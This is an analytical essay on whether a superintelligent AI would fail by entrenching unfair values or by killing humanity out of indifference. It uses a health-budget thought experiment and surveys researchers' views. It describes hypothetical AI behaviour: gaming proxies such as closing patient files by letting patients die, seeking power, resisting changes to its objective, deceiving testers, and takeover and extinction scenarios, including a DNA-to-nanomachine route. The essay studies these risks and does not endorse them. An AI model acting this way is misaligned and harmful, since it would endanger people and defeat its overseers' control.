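# Whether a superintelligent AI would fail by building unfair societies or by causing human extinction

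## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

Companies and governments already use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan or a job interview, and many researchers expect later systems to outdo people at most intellectual work. Some of those researchers think such systems could fail very badly, but they disagree about how. One group expects a powerful AI to build human prejudice and the interests of particular factions into institutions that people could no longer undo. Another expects it to have neither goodwill nor malice toward people, and to kill them as a side effect of doing something else. Which view is right affects whether effort should go into the values people can see in an AI's output or into the process that gives the AI its values.

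### An AI that runs a health budget

Suppose a country with two equally populated regions, North and South, hands its health budget to an AI. Each year the AI decides how much money each region gets, which hospitals open or close and which drugs to buy. The AI is a superintelligence, meaning an AI that substantially exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including strategy and science. Ministers can read its plans, but they can't reliably tell a good plan from a bad one that looks good.

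The AI's objective is whatever its training or instructions lead it to bring about. Ministers intend the AI to improve every patient's health and to count every patient equally. An AI system is misaligned when what it pursues differs from what the people responsible for it intend, and the ministers' AI could be misaligned in at least two ways.

An objective has a wrong weight if it includes everyone's interests but counts some people's for too little. An example is an objective that adds up everyone's health but counts a Southern patient at half the value of a Northern one. The damage can be mild or severe, depending on how money turns into health. If each extra pound helps less than the one before, along a logarithmic curve, the AI maximises ln N + ½ ln S, where N and S are the two regional budgets, and gives two thirds of the money to the North and one third to the South. Southern patients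 die earlier than they should, but they still have hospitals. If every pound helps exactly as much as the last, the AI sends the South nothing, and it would do the same even if it counted a Southern patient at 0.99 of the value of a Northern one.

The objective might instead leave out patients' health. Because health is hard to measure, the ministers give the AI a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, which they train or tell the system to increase. Their proxy is the number of patient files closed within thirty days per pound spent. This works for a while, because curing people is a decent way to close their files, but a superintelligence will find other ways. A file also closes when a patient gives up, moves abroad or dies. This error is called a missing value, because something people care about does not appear in the objective at all. The AI is indifferent to patients, meaning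 that it gives their wellbeing no weight but does not wish them harm. It would cure everyone if cures were the cheapest way to close files.

Proxies of this kind are older than AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, used companies as an example in Democracy Now!'s 2023 broadcast discussion *Artificial Intelligence “Godfathers” Call for Regulation*. Society wants companies to provide useful goods and services but can't dictate that directly, so it has them maximise profit within the law. Companies then find loopholes or influence the laws themselves. Bengio worries that an AI could likewise follow its instructions literally but miss their intention.

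In the health ministry example, auditors notice that the South gets too little and forbid any gap in spending per head. This is a surface correction, a change that removes an unwanted output or behaviour without changing the objective that produced it. The auditors then see fair figures whichever objective the AI has. If it has the half-weight objective, the rule helps by moving money to the South. But the AI still values Southern health half as much as Northern health, so it will favour the North wherever the rule doesn't apply, perhaps by sending the experienced surgeons there and spending the South's equal share on new car parks. If it has the closed-files objective, both regions get an equal share of a service that isn't meant to make anyone well.

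### Is alignment the bias problem on a larger scale?

The claim that the two worries are fundamentally one problem reached a wide audience through Kelsey Piper's Vox article *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* (Piper, 2022). Piper contrasted researchers in "AI ethics", who study privacy and bias, with researchers in "AI alignment", who fear that human oversight will stop working as systems grow more powerful. Her example of bias is a system that refuses women a credit limit it would grant a man with identical qualifications. She wrote that alignment is in some ways the bias problem on a much larger scale, because in both cases people hand decisions to systems that they don't fully understand and can't always audit. She attributed the limited danger of the systems of that time to their poor model of the world and their few ways to exercise power, both of which other teams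 were working to improve.

One writer, in a reply for a forum of effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources), called the comparison "exactly wrong". The writer argued that bias is a bounded problem, which concerns unfair treatment of particular groups and doesn't cover human extinction, while alignment has to deal with an AI that might take nearly any action, most of which would have nothing to do with discrimination. The writer added that people in alignment would rank an AI that merely reproduced the systemic racism of the United States among the best 0.01% of outcomes.

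No calculation supports that number, and the writer admitted to being unsure of the reasoning but was confident in the conclusion that the two fields should cooperate anyway. The number reflects the view that an AI that reproduces an unjust society would at least keep a society with people in it, while most objectives an AI might end up with would preserve neither. This view depends on value fragility, the claim that slightly different values lead to very different outcomes when pursued to the extreme.

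Piper and her critic disagree less than the words "exactly wrong" suggest. Piper is comparing the cause, which is that nobody understands or can check the system, while her critic is talking about how large the damage could get. Both could be right. The harm also looks limited partly because of what ethics researchers have chosen to study. Giving the South half weight does modest harm in a program that ranks loan applications, but it might do enormous harm in a superintelligence that controls the food supply and the hospitals.

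### Strawberries and bridges

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on the danger, objected to treating the problem as one of ethics at all. A Cornell computer scientist had cited a seminar on the societal and ethical challenges of AI as a sign of progress. Yudkowsky replied, in an exchange reproduced in *Yudkowsky on AGI ethics*, that he expected "ethical" discussion to do more harm than good, since it would draw attention away from the technical questions that determine whether people survive. The ethics of bridge-building, he wrote, is "to not have your bridge fall down and kill people". His point was that everyone agrees on that, and the hard part is the engineering. He was discussing the ethics of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and not bias in the software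 of the day, though readers have taken him that way.

The same post gives a test case for his view, in which an AI must make two strawberries that are identical down to the cellular level without causing anything weird or disruptive. The task needs extremely high intelligence but hardly any moral judgement, because it involves no regions to weigh against each other and no contested idea of fairness. According to the post, if developers must settle moral philosophy before their strawberry-maker is safe, they have made a catastrophic design mistake and should start again. Yudkowsky's broader principle is that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that prevents later ones from destroying the world, meaning the plan that requires the least dangerous thinking from the machine.

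This is a good argument against the idea that better moral values alone would make an AI safe, since an AI could fail the strawberry task while holding no objectionable view about anybody. It is weaker as an argument that values don't matter. The task has to be done "without causing anything weird or disruptive", and somebody has to teach the system what counts as disruptive. A plan that ruins a river in a distant province disrupts the lives of the people there, but an objective that gives those people too little weight would allow the plan.

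### The people who rank extinction first

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI, ranked the two dangers most bluntly. CNN asked him about Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI group until she lost her job in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. (She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned.) Hinton replied that her ideas "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines outgrowing human intelligence and taking over. Asked whether he stood by this, he gave a fuller statement, printed in Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023). He said that machines replacing humans as the leading intelligence is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, although those are happening now and need urgent attention. Critics have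 sometimes quoted him without that qualification.

Hinton gives another reason for ranking bias lower. At a Toronto conference in June 2023, he called it "relatively easy to fix" compared with the other harms (Hemmadi, 2023, *Existential risk of AI is 'not just science fiction'*). His method, as CTV News summarises it in *'Godfather of AI' shares 6 ways the tech might harm humans*, is to freeze a system's behaviour, analyse it and adjust the parameters. Someone could accept his claim about how hard bias is to fix while rejecting his ranking of the dangers, or the reverse.

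Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, ranked the risks similarly. In *Don't Look Up*, Tegmark (2023) called it shortsighted to focus only on risks such as bias and job losses, because superintelligence could make every other problem moot. In the Democracy Now! discussion, he said that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Tawana Petty of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against discriminatory AI, said there that women such as Gebru had warned about present harms for years while the men now talking about extinction paid no attention. Tegmark replied that choosing between present harms and extinction would be like halting cancer prevention because it distracts from stroke prevention. Petty agreed that the two sides should cooperate, but said that companies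 had dismissed people who warned about present harms.

Tegmark's point about extinction is true, but it holds whatever the cause. Dead people suffer no discrimination, even if an AI let them die because it gave them too little weight. Hinton now describes more than one bad outcome. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, though he conceded that nobody knows how to estimate it. In a later interview with the Guardian, covered in Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*, he warned of a huge gap between rich and poor, mass unemployment and a torn society if people fail to manage the risks.

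### Two research communities

Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher, was spending a year at OpenAI when he gave the talk *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* in November 2022. He said he had thought of AI ethics and AI alignment as near-synonyms before learning that they were "two communities that despise each other". In his deliberately oversimplified account, ethics people mainly worry that current AIs are racist and that greedy companies will misuse them, while alignment people worry that an AI will become superintelligent and kill everyone. He also said that the ethics side is almost entirely on the left, while the alignment side is often centrist or libertarian.

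The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, distinguishes the two fields by what they emphasize. Safety research (his name for the alignment side) concentrates on what happens once AI can rival humanity for control. Ethics research concentrates on present technology, including bias, deepfakes, privacy and energy use. He expected each side to accuse the other of stealing attention, but found that the calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. He places himself mostly in the safety camp, so he is not a neutral observer. On whether talk of extinction takes attention and resources from ethics work, he cites two preliminary studies and treats neither as conclusive. Grunewald found that ethics research gained both during 2023, after the open letters on extreme risk. Friedrich found that test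 subjects who had first read about safety concerns gave more support to work on ethics problems.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, warn that the two-camp story is a stereotype, since the camps overlap and disagree internally. But they identify arguably a root difference in how likely people think an uncontrollable AI is. Alignment researchers generally expect that it will eventually be possible to build agents nobody can control, while ethics researchers generally consider the chance of this negligible or impossible in the foreseeable future. If that's right, much of the dispute about priorities is about this probability, because someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy has no reason to care which way it would fail.

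The vocabulary makes the dispute worse. Bristow and colleagues point out that reserving "safety" for extinction implies that a discriminatory policing tool is not a safety problem for the people it harms, and that "misalignment" can be a euphemism when a biased program has cost someone a job. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) count any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as safety research, including work on bias. Adopting their definition would settle which research counts as safety research, but not how a superintelligence would fail.

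### Four questions inside one dispute

People who argue about bias and extinction are often answering different questions:

- What would the failure be: an unfair order, or an outcome in which people don't count at all?
- Would it kill everyone?
- Do both failures have the same cause?
- Would it help to correct the values that people can see?

Whether an AI has wrong weights or missing values doesn't determine whether it builds an unfair society or kills people. In the health budget example, if returns to spending are constant, giving slightly too little weight to the South's health leaves the South with no hospitals. The closed-files AI, to which nobody's health matters, might produce an ordinary unjust system if rich patients' files happen to be the easiest to close.

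Whether anyone dies, and how many, depends on what the AI controls, what else its plans require, and whether people can still intervene. The term existential catastrophe covers both human extinction and a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects, so an unfair society that nobody could ever reform might qualify. When Hinton and Tegmark rank extinction above bias, they mean present, correctable bias, so their ranking leaves open how a permanently unfair society would compare.

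The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Häggström quotes with approval, states most directly that the two problems share a cause. Shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, users got round its safety measures and obtained both racist slurs and instructions for making methamphetamine. Alexander concluded that the leading companies "do not know how to control their AIs", and that until they do, neither the people who want less racist AI nor the people who want to stay alive will get what they want. The episode partly supports him, because it shows that one weakness in a chatbot can let users get past several kinds of restriction. It does not show whether a superintelligence's unfairness and its indifference would have the same origin.

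Hinton's freeze-and-adjust method for correcting visible values assumes that analysing a system's behaviour will show what is wrong with it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini report that many researchers doubt this, for reasons that apply to both worries. A deceptive system can behave well when tested, and some forms of discrimination depend on how an algorithm reaches its decisions, so checking inputs and outputs can miss them. Aaronson illustrates a different difficulty with the standard thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips converts the whole solar system into them. People could tell the AI not to do that, but he asks how many other things they would have to remember to forbid.

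### What "fundamental" means here

A fault is fundamental here if it lies in how objectives get into the system, not in which value somebody chose to put there. The two kinds of fault are easy to confuse because they can produce identical harm.

Suppose a Northern party wins the election and orders the ministry to count each Southern patient as half a patient, and the AI complies. The AI is doing what the people responsible for it intend, so it isn't misaligned, but Southerners still die as a result. Engineers can't fix this, so it is up to voters and courts. This sort of case is behind the question in *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* of whether an AI should follow whoever bought it, whoever uses it most, or whoever its behaviour affects most.

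Suppose the ministers wanted equal weights and got the half weight anyway. Engineers turned the ministers' aim into a target and a set of examples, and training adjusted the system's internal parameters until it scored well. The system's objective is whatever it pursues after training, and nobody wrote that objective in directly. Researchers call it reward misspecification when the target is wrong, as with the closed files, and goal misgeneralisation when the target is right but the system learns something else that scored equally well in training. For example, if the ministry rewarded good health outcomes, but the best outcomes in the training records came from Northern hospitals, the AI might learn to fund hospitals that resemble Northern ones. The same process could also teach it to pursue something that merely accompanied good health in those records, so that its objective would not include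 health at all.

In that second story, a wrongly weighted value and a missing value both result from the same unreliable process, and a minister who responds by choosing a better value must send it through that process too. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares hold a stronger version, which IBTimes Australia summarises as the claim that the goals developers specify in training will not remain the goals that matter once a system can rewrite itself. If they are wrong, and developers can give a superintelligence an objective that stays in place, the remaining problem is which values to choose, and the ethics researchers' questions become the decisive ones. Hinton's remedy also depends on whether developers can do this. In October 2026 he said that they should make AI systems "really care about us", and IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) notes that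 researchers have no established method for doing so reliably.

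## Why an indifferent superintelligence might kill everyone, and why it might not

If developers can't make a superintelligence care about people, as Hinton hopes they will, it might be indifferent to them. Writers who expect extinction argue that it wouldn't need malice to kill everyone. They reject the natural guess that an indifferent superintelligence would leave people alone, much as most people leave most beetles alone.

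### The argument in five steps

The argument grew out of papers by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2007 and 2008 and by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012. It goes roughly like this:

1. Intelligence doesn't fix objectives, so a very capable AI could pursue almost anything.
2. Almost any objective is easier to achieve with more resources, with continued existence and with nobody interfering.
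3. A superintelligence could secure all of these even if people tried to stop it.
4. People live on resources that the AI could use for something else, and they could interfere with it by switching it off or building a rival.
5. A superintelligence that gives people's lives no weight would therefore kill them or let them die, without hating them.

The health ministry's AI, which counts only the patient files it closes per pound, illustrates how these steps combine. A minister might change its target, which could mean fewer closed files. The electricity that runs a maternity ward could run more of the AI's computers. The target also gives the AI no reason to keep patients alive, because a patient's file is closed when they die.

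Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on the website of his Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In his paperclip example, an AI that left a person alive would make fewer paperclips, because it could have made some from that person's atoms. He thinks most of the danger comes from having only one try, since engineers can learn from a weak system's mistakes but nobody would survive to learn from a mistake that kills everyone. He sets a very low bar for success, writing that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment" and that he would accept a powerful AI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people.

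MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), written mainly by Rob Bensinger, tries to explain why an AI would pursue a goal persistently. It argues that long tasks in an unpredictable world keep going wrong, so a system that finishes them must keep finding new routes to the same goal. The chess program Stockfish already does this. It takes pieces because that helps it win, and it has no feelings about them. The essay then compares humanity to the crabgrass on a construction site and gives three ways people might die: the AI uses up the air, water and sunlight they need, it kills them because they are possible rivals, or its rapid building produces enough waste heat and pollution to make the planet uninhabitable.

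Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) relies on the same reasoning. As *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) summarises it, power and resources help with any goal, even a trivial one, and human goals are unlikely to match the AI's, so the AI comes to treat people as obstacles and has the means to remove them.

### Intelligence without goodwill

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the name "orthogonality thesis" to the claim that intelligence doesn't determine goals. He holds that, with a few caveats, a mind with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) answers the common objection that a superintelligence would see that making paperclips is pointless by citing David Hume's view that reason serves the passions and cannot produce them. An AI could understand every argument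 in moral philosophy and use that knowledge only to predict what philosophers will do.

That answer seems right, but it only shows what is possible. An economist at Econlib, replying to each of Yudkowsky's premises, called "not automatically nice" a flimsy reason to worry, since no species is automatically nice, including ours. He wanted a stronger premise, that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice, and he found that one plausible. The orthogonality thesis implies that intelligence doesn't guarantee wisdom, but it can't be used to estimate how often training would produce an indifferent AI.

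### How many objectives would make an AI seek power?

Bostrom's other claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones. Such an agent might improve itself to get better at whatever it does, or stop people from changing its objective so that its later versions are more likely to keep pursuing it. In MIRI's example, an AI trying to push a ball up a hill would treat a person in its path the same way it treats a wall.

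*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines an intermediate goal as convergent if an agent with a randomly drawn objective is more likely than not to pursue it. The draw favours no outcome over any other, because nobody knows what a future AI will pursue. Imagine two doors, the first leading to a single outcome and the second to a room where the agent can choose among three. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, the agent will take the second door three times out of four.

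Keeping options open is a mild form of seeking power, and in this example it kills no one. To see how much more the mathematics can show, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow applies standard decision theory to an agent with randomly selected desires in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). Gallow finds that the agent leans towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that give it more choices later.

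These biases can conflict. Suppose an agent must pick outcome A, outcome B or a coin toss between C and D, and values each outcome at a random number between 0 and 1. The coin toss averages two random numbers, so its value is rarely very high or very low, and it is the best option about 29% of the time, rather than the third expected if all three options were equally likely to be best. Seizing power opens up many later choices, but it also makes the future less predictable. Discussing a draft of the paper online, Gallow wrote that he had "no idea which of these biases will win out" in a particular decision.

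How much this weakens the extinction argument depends on whether picking an AI's desires at random is a fair way to represent our ignorance of them. Someone could reply that most objectives an AI company would train for concern the future state of the world, and that control over the world is useful for nearly all of those, but this adds an assumption about what the AI is like. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) draws this lesson from Gallow, arguing that nobody can show that an agent will seek power in a troubling way without saying more about its motivations, and probably about its technical design.

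Power can be useful to an agent that doesn't go after it, so *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, following Gallow, separates the thesis that power is useful from the thesis that agents will seek it. Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, gives an everyday example in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She would like some good romance, and ruling the universe would probably help a little, but it would take so much effort that she finds the idea laughable. Whether conquest is worth it for an AI depends on how easy conquest is for that AI. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without obliterating every competitor, partly because they may give some weight to foreigners' welfare. Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that Bostrom's argument needs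 an account of what it means to promote a goal. If it means raising the odds of achieving the goal by any amount, then ruling the universe promotes Grace's goal of finding romance, but that is little reason to expect her to attempt it.

Grace doubts that useful AIs must be the sort of agent this argument describes. A perfect maximiser takes every opportunity to advance its objective, but a thermostat doesn't, and neither would a housekeeping robot built from an enormous number of rules like "if in the hallway, move north". Such a robot could keep a house tidy for years without looking for strange new ways to do it. She thinks buyers might prefer systems like that, for the same reason that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* similarly argues that evolved minds, including human ones, have no single overriding goal from which everything else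 follows.

Yudkowsky replies that the market will select against easygoing machines. In a 2024 thread that MIRI republished as *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he argues that training a system on harder and harder problems teaches it persistence, and that a company whose AI retired to the woods with a solar panel would consider it a failure and build another. A lazy AI might also build a diligent one to do its work. MIRI can point out that the leading companies are openly trying to build goal-oriented models, which counts against one possibility Grace sketched, that most demand will be for systems that transform inputs without trying to bring anything about. It's less clear that persistence on a task leads an AI to want control over everything that affects the task. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) seems to me to frame its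 response correctly in saying that the philosophical criticisms don't remove the safety concern but leave its defenders with more to demonstrate by experiment.

### Could it take over?

MIRI asks readers to picture, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think ten thousand times faster than people, doing about two hundred years' worth of thinking every week. MIRI admits that experiments and construction would slow them down, but expects them to find ways around many of the delays and to beat us as a modern army would beat an eleventh-century one. In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins, then persuades someone to mix the results. The mixture becomes a tiny factory, which builds microscopic machines that spread through the air and kill everyone at once.

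Grace thinks arguments like this misjudge where human power comes from. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean because of knowledge and cooperation built up over generations. Even with John von Neumann's help, the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years. So we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat smarter than any one person to outdo a whole society, particularly if people own it, keep its earnings and don't trust it.

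This objection works well against an AI slightly above human level, but less well against a superintelligence that runs as millions of copies and has read most of what people have written. Grace herself guesses that AIs would be better than people at absorbing knowledge and coordinating. Her objection mostly concerns how quickly AIs could gain power and how long people would have to notice.

She also repeats the whole argument with "corporation" in place of "AI". Corporations pursue goals that differ from ours and are far more capable than any individual, yet few people expect them to end the world. If the reason is that corporations consist of people, she says, then the argument about AI should include that. This probably is the reason, because a company that killed everybody would have no staff or customers, whereas an AI with enough robots would need neither. The date at which AIs can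 run mines, power stations and chip factories without human help is therefore an important part of the argument, but the five steps leave it out.

### Takeover without extinction

An AI could take power from people without killing them all. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt defines takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, and extinction as every human being dead within 300 years as a result. He guesses that a takeover would lead to extinction about 25% of the time and would, on average, kill about half of the people alive at the time.

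He builds these figures up from separate causes. The largest, at 15%, is industrial expansion, in which the AIs' factories kill everyone by boiling the oceans or taking the biosphere apart for materials. He gives another 4% to AIs that actively want people dead, perhaps because training left them with strange preferences about humans, and roughly 5% to the fighting and killing involved in taking over. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so the exact figures matter less than the breakdown. The breakdown shows that a weak AI may be deadlier than a strong one during the takeover, because it can't be sure of winning while so many people are alive to resist.

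The difference between these outcomes may not matter much to someone deciding whether to build a superintelligence, as Greenblatt says, because even survivors would have lost control of their future. But it is very important to the question of what failure would look like, because survivors could still live in a society that treats some of them worse than others.

### The price of sparing people

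The argument that humanity might survive starts from how little an AI would have to give up to spare us. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sky. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for sunlight to reach us and lose only that share of its energy.

Some optimists conclude that the solar system is big enough for everyone. Yudkowsky replies that Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods magnate, has $170 billion, and $77 is as small a fraction of his fortune as Earth's share of the Sun's light, but he won't send you $77. He could easily afford it but has no reason to. This refutes the idea that a superintelligence would spare us just because it would give up so little by doing so, and it's hard to see an answer to it.

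In a reply to Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes a different argument, which assumes the AI has a reason to spare us, but only a very weak one. He guesses that killing humanity would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. Most of what it would lose by sparing us would come from delay, since keeping the Earth habitable would slow its building, perhaps by a month. Greenblatt's estimate is similar, and he adds that storing people as computer simulations of their brains might take even fewer resources, around a trillionth.

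Christiano points out that people spend far more than a trillionth of humanity's income, about $100 a year, on preserving landscapes they'll never visit and respecting gods they don't believe in. Minds that come out of a messy process tend to have messy preferences, and he can't think of a plausible account of AI psychology that would make anyone confident an AI wouldn't care about us even slightly. Our atoms would be worth so little to a superintelligence that even a faint preference for or against our survival would outweigh their value.

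Greenblatt puts the chance of at least this much concern at about 85%, but he lists several ways it could fail to help. The AI might be too impatient to accept a month's delay. It might never get round to such a small priority, as people and organisations often don't. Or several AIs might be racing each other, and one that stopped to protect people would fall behind. Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, more likely than a totally indifferent AI killing us for resources. If he's right, people could die in much the way the five-step argument predicts, but mostly because AIs were competing.

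The AI might also spare people in exchange for something. The simplest argument for this relies on comparative advantage, the economic principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps them for Sylvania's hot dogs, they need only 25 and 45 hours. But this calculation assumes that Sylvania will continue to exist, and doesn't compare the gains from trading with it to the gains from taking its land. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but many were slaughtered because their work no longer covered the cost of their hay. For trade to protect people, they would have to produce more with their sunlight than a superintelligence could produce with the same sunlight, which seems unlikely.

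Christiano and Greenblatt suggest that an AI might keep humans alive because aliens it meets later could offer something in return. It might also engage in what philosophers call acausal trade, cooperating with distant civilisations it can never contact on the theory that they are reasoning about it in the same way. Soares has said that one version of this theory looked like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he examined it, though he grants that an AI might plausibly save records of our brains and sell them to aliens. Nobody has much evidence about such trades, and the possibility of them is at best a reason not to be certain of extinction.

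### Where slight concern would come from

Soares doesn't claim to have ruled all this out. In his essay, he argues only that an AI utterly indifferent to people would kill them. Greenblatt agrees that people would die if such an AI held all the power and nothing outside it gave it a reason to keep them alive. They disagree about whether an AI would be exactly indifferent.

Soares argues that making an AI care a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem, because the AI has to care about actual people and keep caring once it can rearrange the world. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something rather like humans. But such an AI might replace us with an improved version, just as people who set out to preserve nature might end up redesigning it to stop animals from suffering. Yudkowsky makes the same point with Arnault's money. If Arnault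 gave $77 each to random projects until his money ran out, he would fund fewer than three billion of them, and there are far more possible projects than that. Keeping humans alive is one particular thing to want, so there has to be a reason the AI would want it.

The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book includes a parable, in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, about an AI that fills galaxies with puppet shows. In the shows, vaguely human-shaped figures act out whatever the AI's training taught it to like. The shows are complex and clearly influenced by humanity, but nobody is alive to watch them.

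A reader who replied to Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI would have even slight concern for humans at no more than 10 to 15%. The reader argues that if developers had managed to make an AI care about real humans, they would probably have done well enough to prevent the takeover. The same reply gives an example of concern that might help. Suppose an AI loses one point for each living person it kills and gains a thousand points for each star it uses. It would lose more points by killing eight billion people than it would gain from the solar system, but far fewer than it would gain from all the stars it could reach, so it would accept a short delay to spare us. Puppets can't satisfy an objection to killing people who already exist, so Soares's reply is weaker against this kind of preference than against a general fondness for human-like things. Someone would still have to explain how the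 AI came to have this preference.

One reason a superintelligence might not kill everyone is that today's systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing. They begin by imitating people, and most people don't want everyone dead. Yudkowsky, in arguing that value is fragile, imagined an AI whose values leave out one important thing, such as boredom. Grace responded in 2022 that programs trained on photographs almost never produce a face without a nose. An AI that learned human values as well as those programs learn faces might have small errors throughout its values without missing any of them entirely.

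Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, agrees in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence) that a system which gets its abilities from imitating people isn't ruthless by default. He thinks current language models get nearly all of their abilities that way. But he argues that a system can't get far beyond what people already know by imitating them. To found new sciences, he says, an AI must choose actions for their consequences, and algorithms that do this turn harmless-sounding aims into ruthless ones. For example, "it's good if the human is happy" becomes a plan to drug the human, and "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". He concludes that either language models will stay imitators and some other kind of AI will reach superintelligence, or developers will change language models until they too choose actions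 for their consequences. He expects ruthlessness in both cases unless somebody invents a way to prevent it.

A commenter pressed Byrnes on the second possibility, arguing that developers already train language models by trial and error after the imitation stage, and that a system that starts out human-like might keep human-like aims as it learns to plan. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box for thousands of simulated years and asked to build a scientific civilisation. Something would have to decide which new ideas they keep, and he thinks it would have to select for ideas that get results. Over the centuries, what the models had learned from human writing would fade, and the selection process would shape them instead. The commenter replied that if humans in the box managed to invent things, they would also do it by pursuing consequences,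 but their social instincts would keep them from being ruthless, and perhaps an AI could learn to imitate that combination. The commenter still expected that developers would probably make such systems ruthless by accident unless they were careful or very lucky.

Humans show that far-reaching invention and concern for others can exist in one mind. Byrnes doesn't deny this, but he says that evolution built social instincts into us specifically, and that programmers would need to work out how to do something similar. Nobody on either side of this exchange has shown how much human concern is left in a system after long training for results, and argument alone probably can't settle that.

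### What indifference predicts about discrimination

An AI that gives nobody any weight has no reason to prefer the North to the South. If it blocks out the Sun, crops fail in both. An indifferent AI's objective would therefore single out no group, unlike that of an AI that gives some people the wrong weight.

Some groups could still die before others. People who live where the AI builds first would die first, and people in places with large food stores would survive longer. An AI that hadn't yet secured its position might also protect people who were useful to it. Greenblatt mentions that killing fewer people could help it keep human allies for a while. Partway through, the pattern of deaths might look like prejudice against the poor or against one region, when the AI was only pursuing some other goal in the most efficient way.

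Actual favouritism becomes possible again if the AI cares slightly about people. An AI that spares people because of something it learned in training may have learned more about some people than others, or learned to care about a type of person that many of us don't resemble. Greenblatt notes that an AI with a slight preference for human survival might do no more than keep people in a shelter while it destroys the biosphere. It would then have to decide who gets in.

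## How wrong an AI's values must be before the outcome is lost

An AI that cared about people only slightly, or in not quite the right way, might still look after them. If small errors in its values do small damage, it would build a society that is almost good, though perhaps unfair to some of its members. But Yudkowsky has long argued that some small errors would leave a future with almost nothing of value, even if the AI got everything else right.

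### Why values are hard to write down

The philosopher William Frankena listed more than twenty things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, freedom, adventure and a just distribution of goods and evils. Fairness is therefore only one of the things an AI would have to get right.

Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that the things people value don't reduce to one another. Freedom, for example, matters for more than the happiness it brings. A bit more freedom can make someone a bit happier, but a powerful AI that cared only about happiness would have more effective ways to produce it than setting people free, such as keeping a huge number of brains at maximum pleasure.

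The entry concludes that an AI needs an objective containing a great deal of information if it has to do the right thing without consulting people further. Learning facts is different, because a few principles of reasoning work for all of them. Evolution gave people the abilities to find fruit trees and avoid poisonous snakes, and those same abilities later let them work out general relativity. If no similarly small set of principles covers values, an AI could handle a wide range of moral problems well and still fail on the next one.

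Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary machine, the Outcome Pump, which resets time until the outcome its user asked for occurs. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, so the user asks the pump to get her as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user forbids explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck.

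Each ban is only a superficial fix, because the pump is still maximising distance. The user wanted her alive, unburnt and not traumatised, and would have accepted the family dog's death but probably not a stranger's. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

### What value fragility claims

An AI that got nineteen out of twenty human values right might deliver nineteen twentieths of a good future, so a long list of values doesn't by itself make one error disastrous. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky denies that the loss would be so small. He claims that a future which doesn't inherit human values in reliable detail "will contain almost nothing of worth".

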